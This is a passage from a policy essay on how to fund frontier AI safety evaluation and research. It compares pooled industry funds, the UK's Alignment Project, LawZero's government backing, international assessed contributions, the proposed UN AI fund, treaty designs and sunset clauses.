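We cannot credit the common pool with all of this, because every plant in the treated group got random assignment, central payment and the threat of re-checks together, and no group got central payment alone. The 80 per cent is the combined effect of all three, and pooling's share could be most of it or very little. Treating the pool as the main cause would be too generous, since an auditor on a fixed fee who expects no re-check can still save effort by inventing the numbers.

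Koivula and Tlaie's plan pays testers centrally and doesn't let developers choose them. It doesn't assign testers at random or pay them a bonus for accuracy. Koivula and Tlaie call for the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks the first one's work, but they don't build re-checks into the fund. Adding re-checks would be affordable, since a fund that collected $181 million a year could set aside a tenth of it, about $18 million, for second teams to repeat a random sample of tests on the same version of a model.

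Random assignment would be harder for AI evaluators because their skills are more specialised. Almost any competent auditor can sample a chimney's emissions, but an evaluator who is good at biological risks may be useless at finding deception in a model's reasoning. With a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, a given specialism might have only three to choose from. Re-checks would also be limited to what a second team can reproduce, such as test scores. Much of what an embedded evaluator reports is judgement about whether a company's safety practices are adequate, and honest people can disagree about that.

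The fall in emissions is the result that applies least to an AI fund. Once Gujarat's regulator had accurate readings, it could punish plants, even by closing them. A voluntary AI fund could produce equally accurate reports, but there might be nobody with the power to act on them.

### What competition law allows

Rivals who set up a joint fund must also satisfy competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty both prohibit agreements between companies that restrict competition. Sharing the cost of safety research carries relatively little legal risk. Under the American National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harm to competition, and a venture that notifies the authorities is liable for ordinary damages instead of the triple damages it might otherwise face.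 The Act is less certain to protect a fund that examines its members' commercial products.

One problem is that a common fund can reveal sensitive information to competitors. If contributions are tied to spending on AI development, anyone who sees a company's contribution can work out how much it is spending, and an evaluator's schedule can reveal when its next model is due. Koivula and Tlaie discuss competition law in one sentence, arguing that an independent non-profit administrator helps address the concern. It does help with this kind of information, if the administrator keeps the figures from the other contributors. But that protection needs a backup, because the administrator may not stay independent. After Meridian closed, the AI Safety Fund was administered by the contributors' own association.

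Buying evaluations together also carries a legal risk, even with an independent administrator. If the fund paid for nearly all frontier evaluation, it would in effect set evaluators' fees, and competing buyers can break the law by agreeing to hold down a price, just as competing sellers can by agreeing to raise one. Evaluators should therefore stay free to work for governments and donors too. The fund's list of approved evaluators could also look like a boycott to anyone left off it. A list kept by a government would be safer, and California may supply one, since Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed a law creating a state registry of AI auditors.

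The greatest legal risk would come from companies agreeing on how to respond to the fund's evaluations. They have agreed on very little if the fund publishes an evaluation and each developer decides alone what to do about it. But if they all promise to hold back any model that fails, they have agreed to limit what they sell, and good motives may not be a legal defence. Many supporters of a common fund would like that promise, but they would probably need a government to require or authorise it.

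### Leaving the fund

Companies would join the fund voluntarily and could leave at will. Koivula and Tlaie want companies that retaliate against evaluators to be punished, but they do not say who would do it. A voluntary fund's main sanction is expulsion, and an expelled company would no longer have to contribute money or be evaluated.

Suppose four developers each pay $90 million a year into a common fund, and an evaluator is about to publish something that one of them hates. An evaluator paid directly by that developer would fear losing a client, while the board of a common fund would fear losing a quarter of its $360 million. The board may be braver than a small non-profit, but it has much the same reason to choose a gentler evaluator next time. If all four developers prefer gentle evaluators, pooling their money won't stop them from getting one unless people outside the industry control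 the choice.

The fee itself is unlikely to drive companies away. At 0.05 per cent, a company with $100 billion of capital spending would save only $50 million by leaving. A delayed release or a damaging report could cost it far more, so companies would find it easiest to stay while the evaluators were finding nothing serious.

Banking offers a warning that even a compulsory levy gives weak protection if the payer can take its fees to a more lenient examiner. Anthropic compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency pays its examiners mainly from fees on the banks it supervises, which makes it a kind of compulsory industry pool. But banks had some choice of regulator. In 2007 Countrywide, a very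 large mortgage lender, moved its bank to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which also depended on fees from the firms it supervised. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis.

Developers could make leaving harder by paying the trustee several years' non-refundable contributions in advance. The fund could also finish and publish any evaluation already under way when a company leaves. Neither measure would force a departed company to give the next evaluator access. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will eventually reward assessed companies with lower premiums, though they concede that AI's risks may be too widespread for insurers to price easily and that the incentive would depend on strong liability laws.

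A legal duty to undergo independent assessment would do more, and it would not require a treaty. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July, would have the government license independent verification organisations to test whether developers meet safety criteria. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, who helped draft the bill, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep the companies' business. OpenAI has said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments. Licensing alone does not settle who pays, so a developer might still shop around among the licensed organisations. A common fund that assigned them to developers would therefore still be useful.

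Until such a law exists, companies can give as much or as little as they like. They sometimes give to funds they don't run, as OpenAI did with the Alignment Project, a research fund led by Britain's AI Security Institute. One advantage of having a government run a fund, rather than an industry association, is that the government can later make the payments compulsory.

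## The case for governments to open a fund that others join

In July 2025 Britain opened a fund of this kind, the Alignment Project, which pays for research on getting AI systems to do what people intend and to stay under human control. It started with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and invited other governments, donors and companies to join. Six more backers joined, and by February 2026 the total had reached £27 million for 60 projects, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The average is £450,000 per project, and most grants are between £50,000 and £1 million.

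The public backers come from three countries. The British ones are AISI itself, the research funder UK Research and Innovation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Canada's AI Safety Institute and the research organisation CIFAR joined at the launch, and Australia's AI Safety Institute joined in February. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also take part. The rest are philanthropies and investors such as Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* names nearly all the backers but gives an amount only for OpenAI, so it is unclear how much of the £27 million comes from British taxpayers.

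### How the Alignment Project chooses and pays

AISI, part of Britain's science ministry, runs the selection. Researchers first send a short proposal through the ministry's website. AISI checks that the applicant is a real and solvent organisation, then judges whether the idea is relevant, feasible, new and usable, and whether the team can deliver it. AISI received more than 800 proposals from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101.

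Each shortlisted team then spent about a month improving its proposal with an AISI researcher. That researcher took no part in the final assessment, so that nobody would judge a proposal they had helped write. A separate panel reviewed the full applications and a selection board chose which to fund, under the procedure in the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). About one in thirteen applicants received funding.

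An outside advisory board guides the fund's research priorities. One member, the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that is among the fund's 60 recipients. Under AISI's procedure, assessors must consider conflicts of interest, and advisers have no vote on grants. But an adviser can still help his own organisation by shaping the priorities against which the panel scores applications.

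Almost all of this money goes to safety research, which is unusual for a government AI programme, but the fund pays for little else that frontier safety needs. Its rules exclude training, so it can't help much with the shortage of evaluators. It also doesn't send anyone to examine a developer's newest model.

The Alignment Project is also only partly pooled. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria and write its own grant terms, according to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. Limits on publishing results can vary by funder. Universities and non-profits get grants, while companies may get venture capital in exchange for shares.

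Canada's contribution shows that a country can join a funding coalition and keep control of its own money. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reported that four projects would each receive C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year. All four are led from Canadian universities, and the money goes through CIFAR's own research programme. The first year costs C$660,000, and the total would be C$1.32 million if all four were funded for a second year. Canada could have paid for the same projects without Britain, but it benefited from the coalition's larger set of applicants, expert reviewers and some protection against funding the same work twice.

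### How OpenAI's money came in

OpenAI gave $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, in February 2026. This was a fifth of the total and nearly half of the £12 million that the fund had added since its launch. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the grant created no new selection process and did not influence the existing one. The grant let the fund support more projects that reviewers had already approved.

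This works because reviewers can rank proposals before they know the final budget. Suppose each of the 60 projects cost the average £450,000. The fund could have paid for the top 47 without OpenAI's money and all 60 with it, so the grant would have added 13 projects without changing the ranking. This account is plausible because full applications were due in October 2025, four months before OpenAI announced the grant.

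However, this account comes from the donor and covers only one round, which gave OpenAI little to fear. The projects AISI chose to describe are about economic theory, the mathematics of training and LawZero's design for a safer model, and none of them audits OpenAI. Officials who want another £5.6 million for the next round have a reason to avoid topics that would annoy OpenAI. The fund could reduce this risk by publishing its priorities before it accepts company money and by asking companies to commit to several rounds in advance.

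OpenAI chose AISI because it had a mandate covering serious AI risks, experience running research grants, and a large set of proposals that experts had already reviewed. These reasons summarize the case for a government host well. Renaissance Philanthropy, another backer, helps administer the grant, so a company can use a government's selection process without the government handling all the paperwork.

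### Backing one organisation, or paying as a small group

In September 2026 Canada and Germany agreed to a simpler arrangement with a single recipient. LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from the two governments to develop Scientist AI, a system meant to reason openly and have no goals of its own. The Government of Canada (2025) valued the Alignment Project's top grant of £1 million at C$1.8 million. At that exchange rate, LawZero could receive about six times as much as all 60 projects combined.

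The two countries promised separate sums, C$150 million from Canada and €100 million (just over C$160 million) from Germany, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. Together these slightly exceed the headline figure, presumably because of rounding and exchange rates. Both sums go into LawZero's budget, and LawZero decides how to use them within whatever terms each government sets. This is joint funding of one organisation, and it would become a pooled fund only if the two governments set up a common board between themselves and LawZero.

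The share of the C$300 million that counts as safety research depends on one's view of Scientist AI. LawZero hopes it will provide guardrails for other companies' models, which is safety work. LawZero also hopes to speed up scientific discovery, and the ministers talked about technological sovereignty, jobs and homegrown innovation. The money will pay for researchers, a Berlin office and a computing centre in Canada. A country could want all of this even if it had no interest in AI risk. The funding is partly industrial policy, so counting the full C$300 million as safety spending would overstate the total.

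LawZero's history also gives some support to the view that donors should go first. Bengio launched it in June 2025, reportedly with US$30 million from donors. By February 2026 Canada had signed a letter of intent to support it (The Logic, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*), and the joint commitment followed seven months later. Donors built something that governments then wanted to fund. But a research laboratory is useful to a government from the first day, and no government had to hand over any authority to LawZero.

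A small group of states can also announce a programme together. The Quad, which consists of Australia, India, Japan and the United States, has committed $85 million to a Trusted AI initiative, or about $21 million each if the four share the cost equally. The money would be pooled only if it went into one common account, and the figure could instead be the total for four national programmes with a shared name. In government programmes, "trusted" can refer to research on keeping models under control, but also to secure suppliers, reliable data or the promotion of members' own technology abroad. Only money for research on keeping models under control belongs in a comparison with the Alignment Project, so the $85 million is best treated as an upper limit. A group this small can agree faster than the G20, but it leaves other states outside.

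### How to count computing time and credits

Some of the funding in these announcements is not cash. At the Alignment Project's launch, Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. The UK government did not make clear whether the £15 million launch total included these credits. If it did, up to a third of that total could be spent only on Amazon's cloud services.

Computing credits can be valued in several ways, and it matters which value a fund reports. Suppose a supplier gives a fund credits worth £5 million at list price, and researchers use £3 million of them before they expire. Renting equally good computing elsewhere would have cost £2 million, and running the machines costs the supplier £1 million. The supplier will announce a gift of £5 million. The gift is worth £2 million to the fund, because that is the cash it saved, and the fund should use that figure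 to estimate how much research the gift supports.

The £1 million is closer to what the donated credits cost the supplier only if its machines would otherwise have stood idle. If paying customers were waiting for them, the supplier gave up as much as £3 million in sales.

Nvidia's gift of $250 million of computing for British research shows how much a gift's value depends on how it is measured. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own grant, $250 million is almost seven times the size of the whole Alignment Project. If the equipment cost Nvidia a quarter of its price, the gift would cost the company about $63 million. If Nvidia could have sold the same chips elsewhere, the gift would cost it nearly the full $250 million in lost sales. Only the share that safety researchers use is a contribution to AI safety. If they got a tenth of the computing time, their share would be worth $25 million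 at list price, or less if they could have rented it more cheaply.

The other problem is dependence on the supplier. Researchers who build their experiments around one company's chips or cloud need time to move them, so when the free computing ends they may have to pay that company's prices or stop. Model credits make them even more dependent. The UK AI Biosecurity Lab, which has been promised such credits, could move ordinary computing work to another provider, but it could not use another company's credits to test whether the first company's model helps somebody make a pathogen. The supplier might also cancel the credits after an unwelcome result.

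A fund can limit this dependence by taking credits from several suppliers, as AISI does to some extent, since its computing budget covers Amazon and other providers. It can also require suppliers not to withdraw credits during a project, and keep enough cash to finish the work if the credits run out. It should list cash and in-kind contributions separately in its accounts, because otherwise a company could get a board seat with credits that cost it very little.

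### What a government can offer

A government that hosts the fund already has staff. AISI has recruited more than 100 technical people, about twice as many as Harris and Deb wanted their interim institution to hire from scratch. AISI also has priority access to leading models. The Alignment Project's timetable gave it one week to screen the first proposals, and a new foundation with five employees could hardly have screened all 800 in that time. Once that work is under way, other funders can add money without setting up anything of their own.

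A government also has a public mandate. Its ministers answer to a parliament for what they spend, and voters can remove them but not a private donor. This gives a government a better claim than a foundation or a company to decide which risks matter most, at least for its own citizens. The claim gets weaker as the fund becomes more international, because a Kenyan has no more say over a British minister than over an American philanthropist.

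Legal powers could be the biggest advantage, but AISI has few. Founders Pledge noted that Britain's and America's institutes have tested models on a voluntary basis. The EU AI Office has binding powers over frontier developers, so the European Union would be a better host than Britain for a fund whose main purpose was to produce tests that companies must take.

The United States has also moved some way beyond voluntary testing. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the government to evaluate frontier models' hacking abilities before release, with developers granting agencies up to 30 days of early access. That is about as long as an independent evaluation often needs under the AEF-1 standard. No donor could have secured this access by offering more money. But the body that runs the fund doesn't also need the power to demand access. Britain could host the research fund and let the EU AI Office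 use the resulting tests.

### Control by one country

The host government can shape a fund to suit its own interests. Its ministry writes the standard contract, its officials run the shortlisting, and its laws determine who is eligible for money. Under British subsidy rules, for example, a business that has received more than £315,000 in small public subsidies over three years may be ineligible for a grant from the Alignment Project. The project also receives a free worldwide licence to use whatever its grantees invent and can pass that licence on, so another government might ask which British agencies or companies will get it.

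The Alignment Project lets each contributor keep its own criteria and terms. This protects Canada from British control, but it also means the money is not really pooled, so nobody can move Canadian money to a better project in Melbourne.

A host that wanted a properly pooled fund could instead provide the staff, leave the money with an outside trustee, and give every large contributor a vote on the board. Britain would still have plenty of influence, because its staff would write the shortlist. But British ministers would have to accept that they could be outvoted on how to spend British money. I doubt many finance ministries would agree to that for a large sum, though they might for £10 million.

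### Budgets and staff that change

In February 2026 both the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the government promised that a second round would open that summer. By August, AISI stated on its *The Alignment Project* page that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". The page gave no reason. AISI does expect to offer other academic grants, but anyone who had started building a team for the summer round lost at least several months.

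The project has also lost some of the people who ran it. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and members of its alignment team left to found Resolution, a non-profit based mainly in Berkeley, California. No public evidence shows that their departure caused the change of plan, but it does weaken the argument about existing staff, because a fund that relies on a small team of specialists can lose its expertise in a few months.

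Resolution then won a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The full amount is more than four times the £27 million of the Alignment Project, the fund Resolution's founders had left behind. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The Alignment Project took almost seven months from its launch to publicly announcing its grants, though it had to compare hundreds of proposals and Coefficient Giving had to judge only one.

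Donors change their minds too, as the closure of Longview's public fund showed, so unreliable budgets are not unique to governments. A government can also protect the projects it has already approved. AISI normally pays its grantees each month after they have done the work, which keeps taxpayers from paying for work that isn't done but leaves small groups waiting for their money. It could instead transfer the whole grant to a trustee when it makes the award, for the trustee to release monthly. A later budget cut could then stop new grants without interrupting projects already under way. This would not have saved the second round. Only a multi-year commitment, preferably from several governments whose budgets don't change at the same time, would have had much chance of doing that.

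It is too early to judge the research funded in the first round. The fund recommended that projects last between 6 and 24 months, so some will probably run into 2028, and AISI does not appear to have published an assessment of what the finished projects achieved. For now, the Alignment Project is evidence that a government can attract partners and spend their money carefully, but it is not yet clear whether the research makes anyone safer.

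### Security limits on foreign researchers

A government that treats advanced AI as a matter of national security will not let every foreign researcher work on it. The Alignment Project has mostly avoided this problem. It has no nationality rule and accepts applicants from any country who pass financial and anti-money-laundering checks. Applications came from 42 countries and the winning projects from 8. Security vetting could explain the drop, but with only 60 grants, so could the concentration of alignment researchers in a few countries, just as easily.

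The openness is possible because much of the research is mathematics, theory and experiments on models that are already available. But Resolution expects that developers will share the newest models only with outside researchers who have strong security, and that a developer may not always be free to decide who gets access. A government may decide instead. Researchers in some countries then could not do the most urgent work, even if a common fund had approved their grant.

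A fund could partly address this with two budgets, one for open research by anybody and the other for restricted tests that national institutes run on their own premises. The institutes could publish their methods and a summary of the results while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon. Britain, Canada and Australia already share a lot of secret intelligence, so they could probably make this work among themselves. A contributor outside that group would be paying for findings that its own experts could not check. Neither China nor Britain is likely to accept such terms from a fund based in the other's capital.

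## The case for settling the international institution before the money

A fund based in one country starts with that country's contracts, staff and secrecy rules, and other states have to accept them or stay out. Some people would therefore settle the international institution first and collect the money afterwards. They worry most that early choices will be hard to undo. The first donor or government to pay picks the staff and the agenda. By the time diplomats negotiate a treaty, they are bargaining with an organisation that already has a budget, a method and grantees who want it to continue.

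Governments can also withdraw voluntary contributions, which gives them the same leverage over a fund that developers have. If evaluators conclude that a model built in the largest contributor's country is too dangerous to release, that government can cancel its next payment without breaking any law. A voluntary fund also collects nothing from the state or developer that cares least about safety, although its models may need the most testing. A body established by international agreement could require it to pay.

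This claim is partly too strong, because a national legislature can already require developers in its own country to pay for testing, and the American and Chinese legislatures together could reach most frontier developers. But states still need an agreement, because no legislature can require another state to pay, and developers charged by only one country may train their next model somewhere cheaper.

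### Three ways to pay for an international body

*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) reviews the budgets of 20 international organisations and divides their income into assessed contributions, voluntary contributions, and money they earn themselves, mostly through fees and sales.

Assessed contributions are the steadiest form of funding. Each member owes its share every year, even if it disliked the organisation's last report, so the organisation can plan ahead and risk displeasing people. The International Maritime Organization charges members by the tonnage of their merchant fleets and the World Trade Organization by their share of trade, so the members with the most to gain pay the most. Curl wants an AI body to do the same, with a cap on each member's payment. He also suggests keeping votes separate from payments, as at CERN, the European particle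 physics laboratory, where each member has one vote regardless of what it pays.

The obvious way to divide the cost of frontier safety is by computing power, but this makes a cap on contributions important. Suppose a body costs $200 million a year and one member has 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Without a cap, that member owes $140 million and can close the body by refusing to pay. With a cap of 22 per cent, the UN's ceiling for its regular budget, it owes $44 million, and the other members have to pay $156 million instead of $60 million. Many of them have no frontier developer and would be paying to inspect developers in other countries.

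Members owe assessed contributions but can still withhold them, as the United States was doing at the UN before Ted Turner's gift. Organisations usually penalise members who don't pay by withdrawing a right or service. The UN suspended Lebanon's vote in 2023, and the International Telecommunication Union pauses technical assistance. Curl suggests that an AI body could withhold model evaluations, among other things. This would have no effect if the results were public, and it would be an odd penalty for a safety organisation because a government that hasn't paid may be the one that most needs to see them.

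The bigger drawback is delay. Nobody owes anything until states have agreed on a formula, and usually not until enough of them have ratified a treaty.

Voluntary money can arrive as soon as one contributor signs an agreement, and organisations have come to depend on it heavily. It makes up more than 75 per cent of the WHO's annual budget, by Curl's figures, and made up 95 per cent of the International Organization for Migration's in 2024. Curl reports that some observers thought the WHO was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing China's voluntary contributions. That suspicion is hard to test, since the WHO would have needed China's cooperation to learn about the outbreak under any funding system.

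Curl would require the body to be able to do its core work without any voluntary contributions. Suppose an AI body spends $100 million a year, including $40 million on its core work of testing models. If it receives $25 million in assessed contributions, roughly the same share of its budget as the WHO, it falls $15 million short. If it receives $40 million, it meets the requirement and can keep testing even if contributors cancel all other funding. An interim fund has no assessed contributions, so it would fall short by the full $40 million.

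An interim fund could still adopt the rules on earmarking that Curl takes from the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas. These require a minimum number of donors for each project, limit any one donor's share of a programme, and define in advance which restrictions donors may attach. None of these rules needs a treaty, but they make money harder to raise. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million. A cap of 15 per cent of that total would have limited its grant to £4.05 million, and the project would have had to raise the other £1.55 million elsewhere.

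Fees make an organisation less dependent on its members, though they rarely cover all its costs. The International Telecommunication Union got 20.9 per cent of its 2024 budget from sources such as publication sales and filing fees. Curl estimates that an AI body could charge about 45 companies some $200,000 each for a compulsory audit, which he rounds to $10 million a year. He puts the cost of a body that enforces standards at $50 million to $500 million a year, so the fees would cover 2 to 20 per cent of it.

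His audit fee now looks low beside the $10 million that Koivula and Tlaie's plan would collect from a single developer at the bottom of their range. Even a much higher fee would take time to collect, because member states would first have to pass laws making the audits compulsory. Once those laws were in force, a company could no longer cancel its payment after a bad audit result.

Curl's cost estimates give another reason to settle the institution first. They run from about $5 million a year for a body that summarises the science to $10 billion for one that runs joint research or shares AI's benefits, so nobody can work out how large a fund should be until somebody has chosen its purpose. Curl also doubts that money is the main obstacle to the more ambitious bodies. A state that can set standards with a few allies and control chip exports has little reason to defer to an international inspector,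 however well the inspector's budget is designed.

### The UN fund and its different purpose

The UN already has nearly every state as a member and a system of assessed dues. Its officials have also been discussing a global AI fund for more than two years. In September 2024 the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, a group of 38 experts partly funded by donors, recommended a fund "to put a floor under the AI divide". The General Assembly then asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took this recommendation into account (quoted on the UN's *Objective 5.9* page).

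In July 2025, António Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966). The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and help a first group of countries over two to four years. The money would go to countries with almost no AI capacity, for computing power, data, training, adaptable models and a national AI strategy. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members had no such strategy. If the 92 countries the UN counts as especially vulnerable shared the fund equally, each would get between $11 million and $33 million.

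An administrative agent would hold the money, much as a trustee does. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies, recipient representatives and others would guide its decisions. Independent technical panels would assess the proposals, and an advisory group would let smaller donors and civil society comment. The fund would publish its contributions and decisions, and could close once it had met its goals.

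Guterres wanted governments and philanthropies to provide the core funding, but he also looked for new sources. Large technology platforms could donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of their transactions. Raising $1 billion in a year would require $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower. Cryptocurrency exchanges could make similar donations, development banks could lend alongside the fund, and creditor governments could cancel debts in exchange for spending on AI capacity. One model for paying out grants is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which releases money as recipients meet agreed targets.

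The most relevant model for safety funding is Gavi, the vaccine alliance. Donor governments sign legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells bonds against those pledges so that Gavi gets the money at once, and the governments' later payments go to the bondholders. Signing is voluntary, but a government that has signed cannot easily withdraw. According to the United Nations report, the bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. An interim safety fund could copy this without a treaty if a few governments were willing to commit their successors to a decade of payments for a body that might close before the payments end.

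The UN fund's $3 billion would mostly pay for computers and training courses, and almost none of it would pay for testing frontier models. In Curl's classification, the fund belongs with the bodies that share AI's benefits, while a safety evaluator, which would cost about a twentieth as much, belongs with those that enforce standards. The two purposes overlap a little, because a government with trained staff can read an evaluator's report and argue about standards. But adding the full $3 billion to a total for frontier safety would overstate that total.

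The proposed UN fund shows that there are limits to how much an existing institution can speed up funding. Guterres called for the fund again in New Delhi in February 2026, now with a target of $3 billion (News, *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations*, 2026). In July, the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, was still asking for "the establishment of the proposed Global Fund on AI" (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026*, 2026). As of early December, it appears that the General Assembly has not created the fund and no donor has announced a contribution.

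Donors interested in the same problem made their own arrangements. Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026) reported that the Emirates Foundation and the Responsible AI Future Foundation agreed to explore ways to help communities in the Middle East and the Global South adopt AI. They reached the agreement at a roundtable in New York during the Assembly's September session.

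The Assembly has found it easier to create forums. In August 2025 it set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first session in Geneva in July 2026 drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Yet Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI* reported that the UN office supporting both has relied heavily on voluntary funding. So even an organisation that can charge its members may end up relying on voluntary contributions for its AI work.

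The UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Because most of the leading developers are in the United States, waiting for a global institution also means waiting for American policy to change.

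### What a treaty would need before it could work

People who draft AI treaties usually start with powers and institutions and leave the budget for later. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent proposals and then proposes a conditional AI safety treaty. The treaty would apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, the number of calculations used in training. National AI safety institutes or other public bodies would test each such model during development, with access to at least part of its inner workings. If these bodies found the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make the developer pause.

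Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and risk management. Cloud companies would report how much computing their customers used, and inspectors could visit data centres. The treaty would be effective only if the United States and China both joined. The recommended provisions don't cover who pays, so the institutes would presumably run on national budgets, as they do now.

This treaty could not serve its main purpose on the day it entered into force, because somebody would first have to set the threshold. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold spread. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only the computing used for initial training or also the computing used to improve the model later and to answer questions.

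The tests are a harder problem. A government that orders a company to stop an expensive training run needs a result that neither the company nor a rival government can easily dismiss. At present, rewording a prompt can change a model's score significantly, and Britain's AISI has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

Scholefield and colleagues also describe the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may be able to answer biology questions without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests working backwards from evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial with non-experts. Such a trial takes money and months of preparation, and it can start before there is a treaty.

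The institutes would also need a way to accept one another's results, because some may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country. Private auditors would need accreditation standards. Checking where chips are and what they are computing may require hardware that does not exist yet. Scholefield and colleagues think that companies, universities and the institutes can do this research now, and that audits of developers' security could start before it is finished.

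*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) orders the work differently. In Finke's scenario, NATO's members and China cap the computing power a developer may use to train a model, and the difficulty is deciding when to raise the cap. Finke surveyed earlier treaties, on matters from nuclear weapons to the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement.

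Finke would therefore create a new organisation at the start of the agreement and give it five years to propose conditions for raising the cap. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as a country outside the agreement catching up. Like the conditional treaty, the recommendation includes no budget for the organisation.

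A cap needs less evaluation science at first, because inspectors can enforce it without knowing which models are dangerous. They need only a reliable way to measure computing. But within five years the organisation must be able to tell whether the world is ready for stronger models, and Finke calls this an open problem.

One possible condition for raising the cap is that skilled testers cannot make a model produce harmful output. Finke describes a case in which testers spent 3,000 hours on a system and none beat it on all ten test cases. When the organisers opened the challenge to everyone, several people beat all ten within five days. An organisation that trusted the first result would have raised the cap too soon.

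People who want money now reply mainly by pointing to these gaps. Both plans depend on tests that do not exist yet, and only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this kind of work. Suppose it takes three years to train more evaluators and build a test that rival governments accept. If the money started only when the treaty entered into force, the conditional treaty's institutes would spend those three years without a convincing basis for ordering a pause, and Finke's organisation would have two of its five years left to use the test. An interim fund that started three years earlier would remove both delays. Some of the preparation is also cheap, such as the survey Finke suggests of American and Chinese experts on which risks matter and which ways of addressing them look promising.

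People who want the institution settled first can accept most of this, because paying for a test doesn't commit any state to act on the result. Their objection is much stronger when a fund makes choices that belong in the treaty, such as where to set the threshold or which auditors to accredit. The same was true of Harris and Deb's licensing standard. If a fund has used one threshold for three years, negotiators will probably start from that number, even if Beijing had no part in choosing it.

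But settling the institution first could delay the money indefinitely. The UN fund has not opened more than two years after the advisory body recommended it, even though helping poorer countries buy computers is far less contentious than inspecting American and Chinese models. States can also fund a body without a treaty in force or a donor's goodwill. For decades they have paid for one to monitor nuclear tests under a treaty that has never entered into force.

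## Whether a fund can be made temporary or conditional

The states that had signed the nuclear test-ban treaty created its Preparatory Commission, with a provisional secretariat, on 19 November 1996, before the treaty could take effect, according to CTBTO (2025). The commission's work was to last until the treaty entered into force. That hasn't happened, and the commission was still operating on its 30th anniversary in November 2026.

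Founders of an interim AI fund can try to keep it from continuing indefinitely by writing a sunset clause or a handover clause into its rules. They can also make the money conditional. A threshold pledge or a matching offer makes one contributor's payment depend on what others contribute, and staged release makes it depend on progress in the work. For any of these devices, someone has to certify that the condition has been met, and the founders have to decide where unspent money goes.

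### A sunset clause that nobody triggered

The simplest sunset clause sets a date when the fund stops making grants unless the board has voted to continue. The trustee can then return what is left to contributors in proportion to what they paid. Nobody has to certify that the date has arrived, but the founders have to guess it years in advance. A clause tied to an event avoids that guess, though somebody then has to decide whether the event has happened.

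The World Bank opened the Climate Investment Funds in 2008 as a temporary arrangement until a larger UN climate fund could replace them. It is trustee of both funds, the Clean Technology Fund and the Strategic Climate Fund. The Strategic Climate Fund had to wind up "once a new financial architecture is effective" (quoted in Climate Investment Funds, *Future Directions of the Strategic Climate Fund*, 2019). The trustee would then sign no more agreements with contributors, and the fund's committee would choose a date for the last grants.

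The rules for leftover money were fairly complete. The trustee would keep collecting loan repayments until the date set in each contributor's agreement. It would then try to move that contributor's share to a fund with a similar purpose, or send it wherever the trustee and the contributor agreed.

The trigger was the weak part, because neither the UN climate talks nor the fund's own documents defined "financial architecture" or "effective". When the UN's Green Climate Fund approved its first projects in 2015, nobody could point to a rule that required closure at that point. The committees of the two funds had already postponed a decision around November 2014, according to *Climate Investment Funds Monitor 11* (2015), a newsletter from the Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the World Bank. In June 2016 they postponed it again, until June 2019 (*Climate Investment Funds Monitor 14*, 2016).

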